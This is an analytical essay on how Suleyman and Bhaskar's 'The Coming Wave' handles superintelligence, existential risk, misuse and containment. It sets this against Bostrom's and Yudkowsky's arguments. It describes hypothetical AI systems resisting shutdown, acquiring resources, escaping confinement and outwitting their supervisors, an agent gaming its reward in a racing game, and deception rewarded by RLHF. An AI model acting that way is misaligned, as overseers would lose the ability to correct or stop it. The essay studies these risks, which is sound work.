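# The Coming Wave on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

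## The debate over superintelligence before the book, 2010 to 2023

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living organisms. Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They argue that almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it has spread everywhere, that these two will do the same, and that nobody yet has a plan for keeping control of them. The catastrophes they describe in the opening chapter include engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and automated wars. They give less prominence to human extinction caused by a machine much more intelligent than its makers. This is a little surprising, because by 2023 researchers and philosophers had debated that possibility for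 decades, and Suleyman had associated with them since at least 2011.

In that debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. The book's glossary defines it more strictly, as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that the Washington think tank Brookings quotes in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Suleyman and Bhaskar also write of existential threats to nation-states, meaning the overturning of the political order, and the two uses are easy to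 confuse.

### The argument for existential risk

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

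Good's reasoning shows that a loop could exist, but not that it would run away. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has done more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, opened a long paper on the subject with Good's paragraph and treated the explosion as a problem about reinvestment. The process accelerates if each gain in intelligence produces a further gain of about the same size or larger, and peters out if the gains shrink quickly. He presented the outcome as an open question. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge had given a reason to think people would try the experiment anyway. In a 1993 paper for NASA, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he argued that the prize for building superintelligent machines was so large that people would stop at nothing to be first.

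High intelligence does not in itself make a machine dangerous, but Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot count on it to make the machine wise or able to see what its makers really wanted. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care about human welfare or about the number of grains of sand on a beach, and its intelligence would not push it from one goal to the other.

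His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals, because certain things help with nearly any project. These include acquiring more resources and staying in operation, since a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, explained that the danger comes from "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that are not benign, which the AI would come upon while pursuing a goal that might itself be harmless.

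Bostrom's best-known illustration, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a machine with the goal of making paper clips. In Brookings's retelling, the machine first draws resources away from all other activities, because paper clips take material and energy. People notice and want to stop it. The machine can work out that being stopped would mean fewer paper clips, so its own survival becomes a subgoal, and people, previously competitors for resources, become a threat. Because it is much smarter than they are, it probably wins. The goal is deliberately trivial, to show that a machine could be dangerous without malice and without being built as a weapon.

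In a modest real counterpart, developers trained a software agent on a racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming this would lead it to win the race. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished. This is good evidence that people often specify a different goal from the one they have in mind, but not for the other part of the argument, that an agent will try to gather resources or prevent its own shutdown, because this agent did neither.

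Yudkowsky drew the bleakest conclusion, that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence. He argued that only a small share of possible goals would leave room for human beings, that developers do not know how to install a goal of their choosing, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist correction, so developers would not get a second chance after a serious mistake. By 2023 he put the probability of doom close to 100 percent. Nate Soares, his later co-author, makes the related point that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than crafting them part by part, and that the drives that emerge may be alien. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) takes up this point.

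Yudkowsky's conclusion goes well beyond Bostrom's two theses. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which of them a company will produce. Concluding that extinction is nearly certain also requires assuming that the safe goals are a very small target, that training will miss it, and that there will be no second chance. Most of the later dispute is over these assumptions. Bostrom wrote in terms of possibility and likelihood, but he was still worried. In a Financial Times profile, *Artificial intelligence* (2016), he compares humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb".

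In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote mainly about the long term, whereas Suleyman and Bhaskar would focus mainly on the short term in *The Coming Wave*.

### Two kinds of sceptic

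Some critics, prominently Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubt that AI will reach superintelligence, at least with current methods. In 2023, Brookings reports, he and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence, however long it trains, because understanding comes from dealing with the world that words describe. LeCun also expected general intelligence to take years or decades of work rather than arrive in a single event.

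If LeCun is right, Good's loop will not start soon, and engineers have time to learn how to make each generation of systems safe. His objection does not affect Bostrom's two theses, however, because they apply to any sufficiently capable agent, whenever somebody builds it. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg, has made a more practical reply. He agrees with LeCun that a safe way to build AI may well exist, but points out that nobody yet knows what it is and that nothing would prevent half the world from building AI in some other way.

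The other kind of sceptic argues that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. One such critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. Fisher and Severini report that she and Émile P. Torres have also argued that techno-optimism and the transhumanism that goes with it rest less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

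Brookings published a milder version of the argument in 2025. It accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but recommends that policymakers spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms. That ranking relied on the judgement, now outdated, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Arguments for putting present harms first usually depend partly on doubts about AI's capabilities, because someone who sees a real chance of extinction within a decade or two cannot easily put it second.

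### Suleyman, Bhaskar and whose views the book states

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis and Legg. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the founders wanted to build a system that could imitate and eventually outperform all human cognitive abilities, from vision and speech to planning and imagination, and ultimately empathy and creativity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were then warning against carelessly building a very similar kind of system.

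DeepMind's founders must have known about the warnings. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the main backers of existential-risk research, has said he approached DeepMind because he thought AI companies should know the safety argument. Suleyman also encountered the argument at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in 2011. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a strong interest in existential risk, that it might have been the first proper meeting on AGI safety. At the end of the day, the attendees passed round a sheet of paper and each wrote down when they expected AGI, and their answers varied hugely. Suleyman told the story as a joke about a community obsessed with timelines, but he referred to that community as "we".

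Four years later he sounded like a sceptic of the second kind. In a 2015 talk, which Business Insider covered in *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*, he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He said AI would be a tool that people control and whose capabilities they limit, as they do with washing machines or tractors. That comparison assumes the point in dispute, since Bostrom's second thesis is a reason to expect that a capable enough system would not stay within such limits. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) were more measured in *General Purpose Learning Machines*. They wrote that everyone should take the safety and ethics of AI very seriously, but denied that human-level AI was imminent. They expected the remaining technical problems to occupy a generation of researchers, which would give the field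 time to work on safety.

By his own later account, Suleyman worried in these years mostly about what people might do with the technology. A few years after founding DeepMind, he warned a dozen technology executives on the American West Coast about lost privacy, misinformation, new cyberweapons, mass unemployment and concentrated power, but they were unmoved. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor showed how cheap DNA synthesisers had become and concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman writes that the presentation troubled him for months. Neither his account of the seminar nor his account of the earlier warning mentions rogue superintelligence.

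Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Suleyman moved to a policy role at the parent company in 2019. In 2022 he left to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Inflection raised over a billion dollars and made a chatbot called Pi. When the book came out in September 2023, Suleyman, its principal author, was running a company with a stake in how governments regulated AI.

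Bhaskar came to the subject from publishing, where he co-founded Canelo, and was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind between 2017 and 2019. He has said little under his own name about AI risk. His previous book, *Human Frontiers* (2021), is about the future of big ideas and whether they are getting harder to find. The closest thing to a statement from him is a summary, also titled *The Coming Wave*, that he and Suleyman wrote for the Next Big Idea Club and that he read for the audio version. They describe AGI or superintelligence as "a putative and uncertain existential threat to humanity", due at some hazy point in the future, and ask readers to look instead at a nearer stage, which they call artificial capable intelligence.

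The summary uses "we", but most of the book uses "I". The narrator is plainly Suleyman, since he describes founding DeepMind and attending the DNA seminar. Both men hold the copyright, and Bhaskar has never publicly distanced himself from the argument. Still, it is safest to treat the book's judgements about superintelligence as Suleyman's, with Bhaskar's assent.

### Two open letters in spring 2023

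The argument reached a mass audience when the book was nearly finished. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but a signature was poor evidence that someone accepted the paperclip argument. The letter asks whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it also asks about propaganda and lost jobs, and a single footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper that Gebru co-wrote. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks that current methods will not reach general intelligence on their own, also signed.

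Suleyman is not on the list of most prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute issued that May. The list is only a sample, but it includes Emad Mostaque, the head of another AI company, and the institute is unlikely to have left out a co-founder of DeepMind if he had signed. Hassabis refused outright. He argued that a pause would bind only those who agreed to it, and that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so many more people could build dangerous systems at home once it ended. Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the request was far too weak. He wanted governments to ban frontier development and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

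The second text was shorter, and its signatories included the people who ran the laboratories. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) reports that on 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman signed it as chief executive of Inflection AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him with Hassabis, Legg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bhaskar is not among the names displayed. Within two weeks, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI.

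In August 2023, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, contrasted his apparent scepticism in 2015 with his signing of the statement. Its author also complained that Inflection took a prosaic approach to safety and had no evident plan for misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Signing had not committed Suleyman to such a plan, because the statement does not specify how extinction would come about. Someone who feared an engineered pandemic could sign it as readily as someone who feared a machine with goals of its own.

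## The 2023 argument: capable AI and misuse before superintelligence

In September 2023, less than four months after signing the statement on extinction, Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that talk of existential risk had been a distraction from "like 101 more practical issues". His examples were privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation, according to Confino's *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’* (2023). The book he published that month is mostly about the damage that people could do, within a few years, with AI systems far more capable than those of 2023 but still short of AGI, whereas his remarks in the interview make him sound like the critics who put present harms first.

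### Reasons for setting superintelligence aside

Suleyman does not think anyone can say when AGI will arrive. People are "really bad at making these estimates", he told 80,000 Hours, and when he put a runaway AI ten years off, he meant only the medium term. Wally Boston, summarizing Suleyman and Bhaskar, reports that they expect AGI to arrive gradually rather than all at once. On that view, systems will grow more dangerous for years while a government waits for experts to agree on a date.

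In the fourth chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes to "refocus the entire debate around near-term capabilities" instead of getting distracted by consciousness, according to *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, a reader's collection of extracts. The Society of Professional Economists' review of Suleyman and Bhaskar's book quotes a similar line, "All that matters is what the system can do", and remarks that he is sidestepping the debate about AGI. But focusing on capabilities isn't enough to turn the debate away from superintelligence, because Bostrom also defines superintelligence by performance. A reader can agree that only capabilities matter and still worry most about the most capable systems.

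Much of the argument comes from Suleyman's experience of trying to interest policymakers in the risks of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the obsession with superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction", because officials who heard about recursive self-improvement (AI improving its own design) decided that the subject was speculative and not for them. People who had barely heard of AGI knew about the paper clip thought experiment. National security officials did pay attention when he talked about misuse by terrorists and other hostile groups.

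This is a claim about persuasion, and a risk can be real even if raising it first is a bad way to persuade ministers. Suleyman more or less conceded this when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him about misalignment. He said he had been talking about tactics, and that ten times as many people should be working on the problem. He also thought that raising superintelligence had been premature even in 2020, but that the tactical difficulty had largely passed by 2023, when anyone could try a chatbot and imagine one a hundred times better.

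Suleyman's strongest argument is that a catastrophic attack using AI could easily come before superintelligence. Bostrom's scenario requires a machine that can outwit everyone, whereas a terrorist group that wants to start a pandemic needs only access to a system that is good at biology. Suleyman and Bhaskar add that the nation-state is the most important actor in controlling technology, and that the new technologies will strain it just when people need it most. Anyone who fears superintelligence therefore has reason to care about these earlier shocks too.

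### Artificial capable intelligence and the Modern Turing Test

Suleyman wants people to watch for a stage he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI), when AI can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. He proposed a test for ACI in the book and explained it two months before the book came out, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023).

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge converses by text and guesses whether the other party is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought language models had nearly passed it, or already had, but that this didn't make their effects on society any clearer. His Modern Turing Test replaces the conversation with an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000.

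The AI would first have to research the market and design a product that people might buy. It would then find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and the contract, arrange delivery, and create and run a marketing campaign. The hard part would be coordinating these tasks for months with little help. A person would still register the company, open the bank account, sign the documents and approve the plan at various points.

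In July 2023 Suleyman thought many of the ingredients for capable AI existed. Models could write text and make images, and a program called AutoGPT could chain together tasks that language models carried out. He said developers still lacked hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into subgoals and combining the results, and a reliable memory that could draw on accurate, current information about, say, components or shipping. Even so, he thought a system like this "could be as little as two years away", and that developers should probably pause before releasing it.

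The book's forecast is bolder. A LessWrong review quotes its prediction that an AI will pass with "a few minor human interventions within the next year". Full autonomy would probably follow within three to five years. Suleyman later told 80,000 Hours that his two-year figure also allowed for minor human oversight, so he had given two different dates for roughly the same achievement.

The test is a useful measure of capability because nobody can pass it just by talking well. But it is very demanding, since turning $100,000 into $1 million in three months means more than doubling the money every month. Most competent shopkeepers would fail, and an AI could fail too and still be dangerous. The result also depends on the competition. The first AI to spot a gap in the market might make $1 million, but ten thousand copies chasing the same gap would compete away the profit.

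Suleyman uses retail as a stand-in for a general ability to get things done. He wrote that a system able to pass the test could also help win elections, or hack into a rival's core systems and take them over. This is plausible, because those projects also involve long chains of varied tasks. But some of the harms he fears require much less. To coach somebody through making a pathogen, a model needs extensive knowledge of laboratory work, but not the ability to run a business for three months. Serious misuse could therefore begin before any system counts as ACI.

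### Why spread is the main danger

When Wiblin asked whether Inflection's enormous training runs were speeding up a dangerous race, Suleyman replied that the main threat to the stability of the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", not the existence of powerful models. He thought centralised power was equally bad in a different way, because it could lead to authoritarianism. To show how fast capabilities spread, he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar performance from models about a hundredth of the size, which are much cheaper to run.

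Suleyman and Bhaskar give four features that make AI, synthetic biology and related technologies hard to contain. One is asymmetry, which means that a small group can have an effect out of proportion to its size. In Ukraine, a relatively untrained force armed itself with affordable consumer technology and delayed a conventional army. In the WannaCry cyberattack, hackers working for North Korea used a tool that American security services had developed. The attack did not depend on AI, but it shows that even a very capable state can lose control of its own weapons.

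Hyper-evolution is the speed of improvement. When engineers can test designs in simulation, they can develop physical products and even organisms at something like the pace of software, which leaves regulators less time. Omni-use is a broader version of dual use, the term for technologies like satellite navigation, which began as a military system and now has mostly civilian users. AI has so many uses that nobody can list them in advance, and a government cannot easily ban the harmful ones without losing the rest.

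The last feature is autonomy, a system's ability to act without a person approving each step, sometimes using strategies its makers did not foresee. It fits awkwardly with an argument about misuse, because an autonomous system could do harm that no user intended. In the chapter on the four features, Suleyman and Bhaskar also write that humanity may "no longer be at the top of the food chain" (quoted in *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*).

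The most vivid example of asymmetry in The Coming Wave is a university seminar on DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order. The professor explained that they cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench, and that anyone with graduate training in biology, or the enthusiasm to learn online, could use one. Such a person might soon make a pathogen more contagious and lethal than anything in nature, perhaps one that spreads without symptoms or resists treatment.

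Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the audience squirmed, then began to object that such diseases must be difficult to create and that somebody could surely lock down the databases or secure the hardware. These were the right objections to raise, though Suleyman treats them as evasions. Printing DNA is only one step. An attacker also has to know which sequence to print, turn it into a working pathogen, grow it and release it. In Suleyman's account, the professor concluded that one person could probably already kill a billion people and needed only the motive, but Suleyman does not go through those steps one by one.

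Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that an AI model could aid misuse by acting as a coach, suggesting where to buy equipment and what to do when an experiment fails. He added that the same knowledge was already on the web, so people should ask how much new risk a model creates. He thought Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and he was glad that such models were available.

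His warning about "naive open source" concerned later models, a hundred to ten thousand times larger. If developers kept releasing every generation, he said, small groups and perhaps individuals would acquire powers like those of a state. Wiblin argued that restrictions had to begin before free release became a fixed expectation, and Suleyman agreed. He also admitted to "a total conflict of interest", since he ran a well-funded company that would benefit if its open rivals faced restrictions.

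Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, questioned this position in his 2023 Washington Post review, *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*. He pointed out that many experts think wide distribution is the best way to find and fix faults in AI systems. That is a good argument for releasing a model like Llama 2, but a much weaker one for releasing a model that can give real help with a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

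### Threats to states and threats to the species

In the opening chapter, the existential threat is to nation-states. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a bargain in which citizens let the state monopolise force and expect order and public services in return. Cyberattacks, misinformation, mass unemployment and accidents would make it harder for the state to provide them. The technologies behind these problems would also help some governments watch everyone all the time. Some countries could collapse and others could become tyrannies, which would be terrible, but humanity would survive.

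*The Coming Wave* gives much less attention to the threat of extinction. A LessWrong reviewer found the phrase "an existential risk to the species" well into the book and complained that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure would look like. Even the seminar's scenario of a billion deaths falls short of extinction. It would be far worse than any war or pandemic in history, but about seven in eight people would survive. To argue that extinction is possible, an author has to describe either a pathogen that reaches almost everybody or a machine that people cannot stop.

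Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to frame the book around the nation-state because people of all political views care about the stability of the current order. The book's limited attention to extinction is therefore not a reliable guide to how likely he thought it was. In the same interview he said he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade".

### Problems with the argument

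If nobody can date AGI, it may be three years away or thirty. That uncertainty is a reason to prepare for the early dates as well as the late ones, particularly if preparation takes a long time. Wiblin made this point to Suleyman, saying that ten years is not long for a problem that could be very difficult. Suleyman and Bhaskar apply the same reasoning to engineered pandemics and automated wars, writing that "even a slim chance of outcomes like these requires urgent attention". They give no reason why it should not also apply to superintelligence.

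In the opening chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to match people at a great variety of tasks within three years. That doesn't meet the strict definition of AGI in their glossary, but many researchers would call it AGI or something close. The forecast seems at odds with the article in which Suleyman places AGI and superintelligence at "some hazy point in the future". Both can be true only if there is a long gap between systems that match people at most tasks and systems that far surpass them. I. J. Good argued that the gap might be short, since designing AI is itself one of the tasks.

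Suleyman replied that he saw no sign of a runaway process and that developers would have to build the worrying capabilities on purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was working on neither autonomy nor recursive self-improvement. This may be true of one company, but in the book he argues that national rivalry, profit and open research will drive scores of competitors to develop these technologies whatever regulators do, which makes it hard for him to rely on developers' restraint. He seems to have recognized this difficulty, because in the same interview in which he called existential risk a distraction, he suggested that self-improving AI should perhaps be a licensed activity, "just like for handling anthrax or nuclear materials", as Confino reports.

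The claim about attention is also doubtful. GZERO Media's *OK Doomer*, written a week after the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, argues that people can fear catastrophe and still care about present problems. Its example is President Biden, who said he had become much more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI. His executive order nevertheless did more about immediate problems than the declaration that 28 countries signed at the summit. One case proves little, but here fear of a rogue machine did not prevent ordinary regulation.

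A critic who puts present harms first can also turn Suleyman's charge of distraction against him. His opening chapter focuses on pandemics that kill a billion people and the fall of states, rather than the practical issues he listed for MIT Technology Review, such as bias and facial recognition. Giansiracusa objected that Suleyman describes his own efforts to raise the alarm and leaves out others who had done so for years. He thought it especially bad that the book does not mention or cite any of the women in a recent Rolling Stone article.

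### The sceptics' reviews and pessimism aversion

Several reviewers doubted the premise that these technologies must spread. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs thought that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Suleyman and Bhaskar support their law of proliferation with a list of 24 general-purpose technologies, from farming to the internet, but a technology gets onto such a list by spreading, so the list can't show how often inventions stay rare. Still, AI is software that anyone can copy and many companies want to sell, so the conclusion about AI may be right even if the law is wrong.

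Mitcham and Fuchs also criticize the proposal for an "Apollo program" on AI safety, one of the book's ten steps towards containment. They borrow the economist Richard R. Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto", in which a country that can put a man on the moon may still be unable to lift its people out of poverty. They argue that international AI safety is a "wicked problem", more like poverty than rocketry. They are right about the politics, since rival governments would have to agree on limits and keep to them, but less convincing about technical research, much of which engineers can divide into separate problems, as they did with the moon landing.

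Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Air University, called it "overly alarmist". He thought it dwelt on the worst cases and neglected the possibility that people would adapt to the technology gradually. Suleyman and Bhaskar do admit that milder outcomes are more probable. But they then need to give some idea of how unlikely the disasters are, and in the opening chapter they say only that the chance of each "may be small". The Society of Professional Economists similarly complained that the book had no tables or charts and contained "countless unsubstantiated assertions".

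In *Trapped in the AI echo chamber* (Dunn, 2023), Will Dunn of the New Statesman argued that fear of AI may be genuine but is "also financially useful", because investors like power even when it is destructive, and because companies that announce a crisis can help write the rules for it. He noted that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, gained $34 billion in market value on the day Sam Altman warned the US Senate about AI. A single day's share price is weak evidence, and a warning can be both profitable and true. Dunn still found Suleyman's two big risks convincing. His more interesting worry is that people who overstate what AI can do will come to think less of human beings, for example by seeing a doctor as only someone who can pass a medical exam.

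Suleyman expected objections of this kind. He attributes many of them to what he calls pessimism aversion, the tendency, especially among elites, to ignore or reject accounts they find too negative. Suleyman and Bhaskar trace it to a fear of facing dark possibilities, and Suleyman admits that he was stuck in it himself for too long. They expect critics to say that change is gradual, that this is another round of hype, that institutions cope better than people expect, and that doomsayers have usually been wrong. They then describe the emotional state of people who say this.

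If the diagnosis is right, the people at the seminar were calm because the alternative was too unpleasant to think about, and their calm was not evidence that the professor was wrong. But the diagnosis does not answer any of the objections on the list. Whether institutions can cope with an engineered pandemic depends on vaccines, surveillance and how hard the pathogen is to make, and a nervous person may be right about all of these. Dunn's remark about money has the same weakness. It explains why a company might issue a warning, but not whether the warning is correct.

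The charge of pessimism aversion is also very easy to turn against Suleyman. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether he is guilty of it himself when he hopes for effective global rules, and his remarks that September give them some support. He had written that containment does not look possible, but he told MIT Technology Review that the panic about regulating AI was "just nonsense" and that "we're totally going to be able to regulate it" (quoted by Confino). Yudkowsky could bring the same charge against him for leaving extinction in the background, though it would prove no more against Suleyman than it does against his critics.

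## Alignment and loss of control in the book, and the existential-risk camp's reply

Suleyman and Bhaskar put misuse first, but they also write about machines that escape human control. The prologue of *The Coming Wave*, which they had an AI write, mentions "systems that are beyond our control". They discuss the subject themselves in the seventh chapter, as part of their account of autonomy, and again near the end of the book, where they propose what to do.

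### Autonomy and the off switch

Suleyman and Bhaskar think autonomy has less precedent than the other features that make the new technologies hard to contain. Every technology has some degree of asymmetry and omni-use, since a small army with a new weapon could always surprise a larger one, and most tools have more than one use. But autonomous systems no longer need people to watch them constantly and step in, so they get less supervision. Engineers can also build and use them without understanding in detail how they work, which makes their behavior harder to predict.

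Suleyman saw a harmless case of this at DeepMind. He said on Making Sense, the American writer Sam Harris's podcast, that he was in the commentary room when AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made a move that an expert commentator took for a disastrous mistake. The commentator needed fifteen minutes to correct himself. The method was unexpected, but AlphaGo was winning, as its developers wanted. When a system acts in the world, an unexpected method can do damage even if the aim is right.

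Suleyman and Bhaskar also write that AGI-like technologies, if they emerge, will present containment problems "beyond anything else we've ever encountered". They put misuse ahead of superintelligence because they expect misuse sooner, so it is a large concession that the later danger will be harder to contain.

The Coming Wave makes technical safety its first step towards containment and calls for an Apollo program to fund much more research on AI safety and biosafety. Part of the work is physical segregation, which means keeping dangerous things where they cannot get out. Biologists already do this, but the book's examples show that it can fail. In 2007 a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute, which has laboratories of the highest security level, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. SARS has escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China.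 Unlike a virus, which gets out only by accident, a capable AI might try to escape.

Suleyman and Bhaskar say the highest-level challenge is to build a "bulletproof off switch" for any technology that threatens to run out of control. They call it an open question how to do this for technologies that are widely distributed or that "might actively resist". Somebody would have to notice the problem in time and be willing to shut down a system on which hospitals or banks might depend. The switch would have to reach every copy, which is impossible if thousands of strangers have downloaded the model. The system would also have to let people use the switch, although Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

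The other nine steps move from the laboratory to society. Suleyman and Bhaskar call for audits, the use of choke points such as advanced chips to gain time, critics who help to build the technology, companies with a purpose besides profit, and governments that understand AI well enough to license it. They also call for international treaties, a culture of admitting failure, a public movement, and coherence among all these measures, since they think none is enough alone.

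Suleyman has seen how hard it is to reform companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues spent two years setting up an outside ethics board for Google, with nine members who had no legal power to block anything. After protests over one member's views, it collapsed within a week. He and his colleagues had also planned to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, but Google's parent company became too nervous to go ahead after the board collapsed. A company that will not keep even an advisory board is unlikely to accept one that can stop a profitable product.

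### Why containment and alignment need each other

In the Marketplace interview *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman described containment as the ability to slow down or completely stop any technology at any point in its development or use. Alignment is the narrower aim of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, which a developer can achieve without making the system safe for everyone else.

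A model that does exactly what its user wants, with no hidden goals or misunderstandings, will help make a pathogen if the user wants one. Closer alignment with such a user makes the model more dangerous, because a less obedient model might bungle the job. The developer can train the model to put the company's rules first and refuse, but that protects the public only if every developer of a comparable model does the same and nobody gets hold of a copy and retrains it. Containment therefore has to cover the people who build, use or obtain models as well as the models themselves.

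In the chapter on what they call the dilemma, Suleyman and Bhaskar add that developers will have to solve alignment every time anyone, anywhere, builds a sufficiently powerful AI. If fifty developers each had an independent 99 percent chance of aligning such a system, the probability that all fifty would succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. Even a published method that works very well would therefore leave a serious risk, unless governments also limited who could build these systems and checked how they did it. This is a good argument for containment, and someone who fears superintelligence can accept all of it.

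However, to contain a system, its operators have to understand what it is doing, anticipate how it might get round their restrictions, and keep control of the off switch. They can do this with a system less capable than themselves, but if it is much more capable, they may be unable to tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, and it may find weaknesses in its confinement that they have overlooked. They could use other AI systems as guards, but to trust those systems they would need to align them.

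Some containment avoids this problem because it takes effect before the dangerous system exists. A government that restricts the supply of advanced chips has to outwit only the companies and countries that want to build a superintelligence, not the superintelligence itself. But Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge that choke points only delay development, and they suggest using some of that time to test the off switch. Once somebody has built a system more capable than the people containing it, containment can no longer substitute for alignment.

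### The 80,000 Hours interview

Suleyman discussed these questions in most detail in a September 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He asked listeners to distinguish between a model that is dangerous in itself and one that enables people with bad intentions to do serious harm. Wiblin suggested that misuse was the concern for the next couple of years, and that a system resisting human control was something to think about in ten years and beyond. Suleyman replied, "That's definitely my take."

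He distinguished this medium term from "very far out", by which he meant twenty years or more. He called the chance of an existential threat within the decade a serious risk in itself. But he never put a number on his "nontrivial percentage", so it is hard to say how much his estimate differed from those of the more worried members of his audience.

Suleyman named two capabilities that could bring the danger closer: recursive self-improvement, and autonomy as a design requirement, where engineers build a system to set its own goals, learn to use whatever tools it finds and make decisions without human oversight. Wiblin pointed out that many people were already trying to build agents that needed less and less oversight, and asked what would hold them back for ten years. Suleyman did not name an obstacle. He said that such work would be only the beginning of a path towards an existential threat,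 and not necessarily a threat in itself.

Progress in alignment also encouraged him. He recalled people saying that models like GPT-3 would always be racist and toxic, but he said developers had found they could control larger models more precisely. Inflection, like its rivals, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training steers it towards answers they prefer. He claimed that Pi, the company's chatbot, resisted every known trick for getting round its rules. This was reasonable evidence about chatbots, because a user can recognise an offensive answer, but much weaker evidence about the kind of system that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one whose plans its supervisors cannot follow.

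Suleyman disliked talk of AI deceiving people, which he considered anthropomorphism, though he called this a technicality. He is right that a machine may have nothing like a human motive for lying, but the risk does not depend on one. If training rewards answers that people approve of, and people cannot check an answer, a convincing falsehood may be rewarded as much as the truth.

Listeners had asked how Suleyman, the head of Inflection, could call for ways of "buying time, slowing down" while building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Inflection had 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips training models and expected to have 22,000 by December. Within eighteen months it might do a training run ten to a hundred times as large as the one behind GPT-4. Wiblin asked whether this would speed up the race towards dangerous capabilities.

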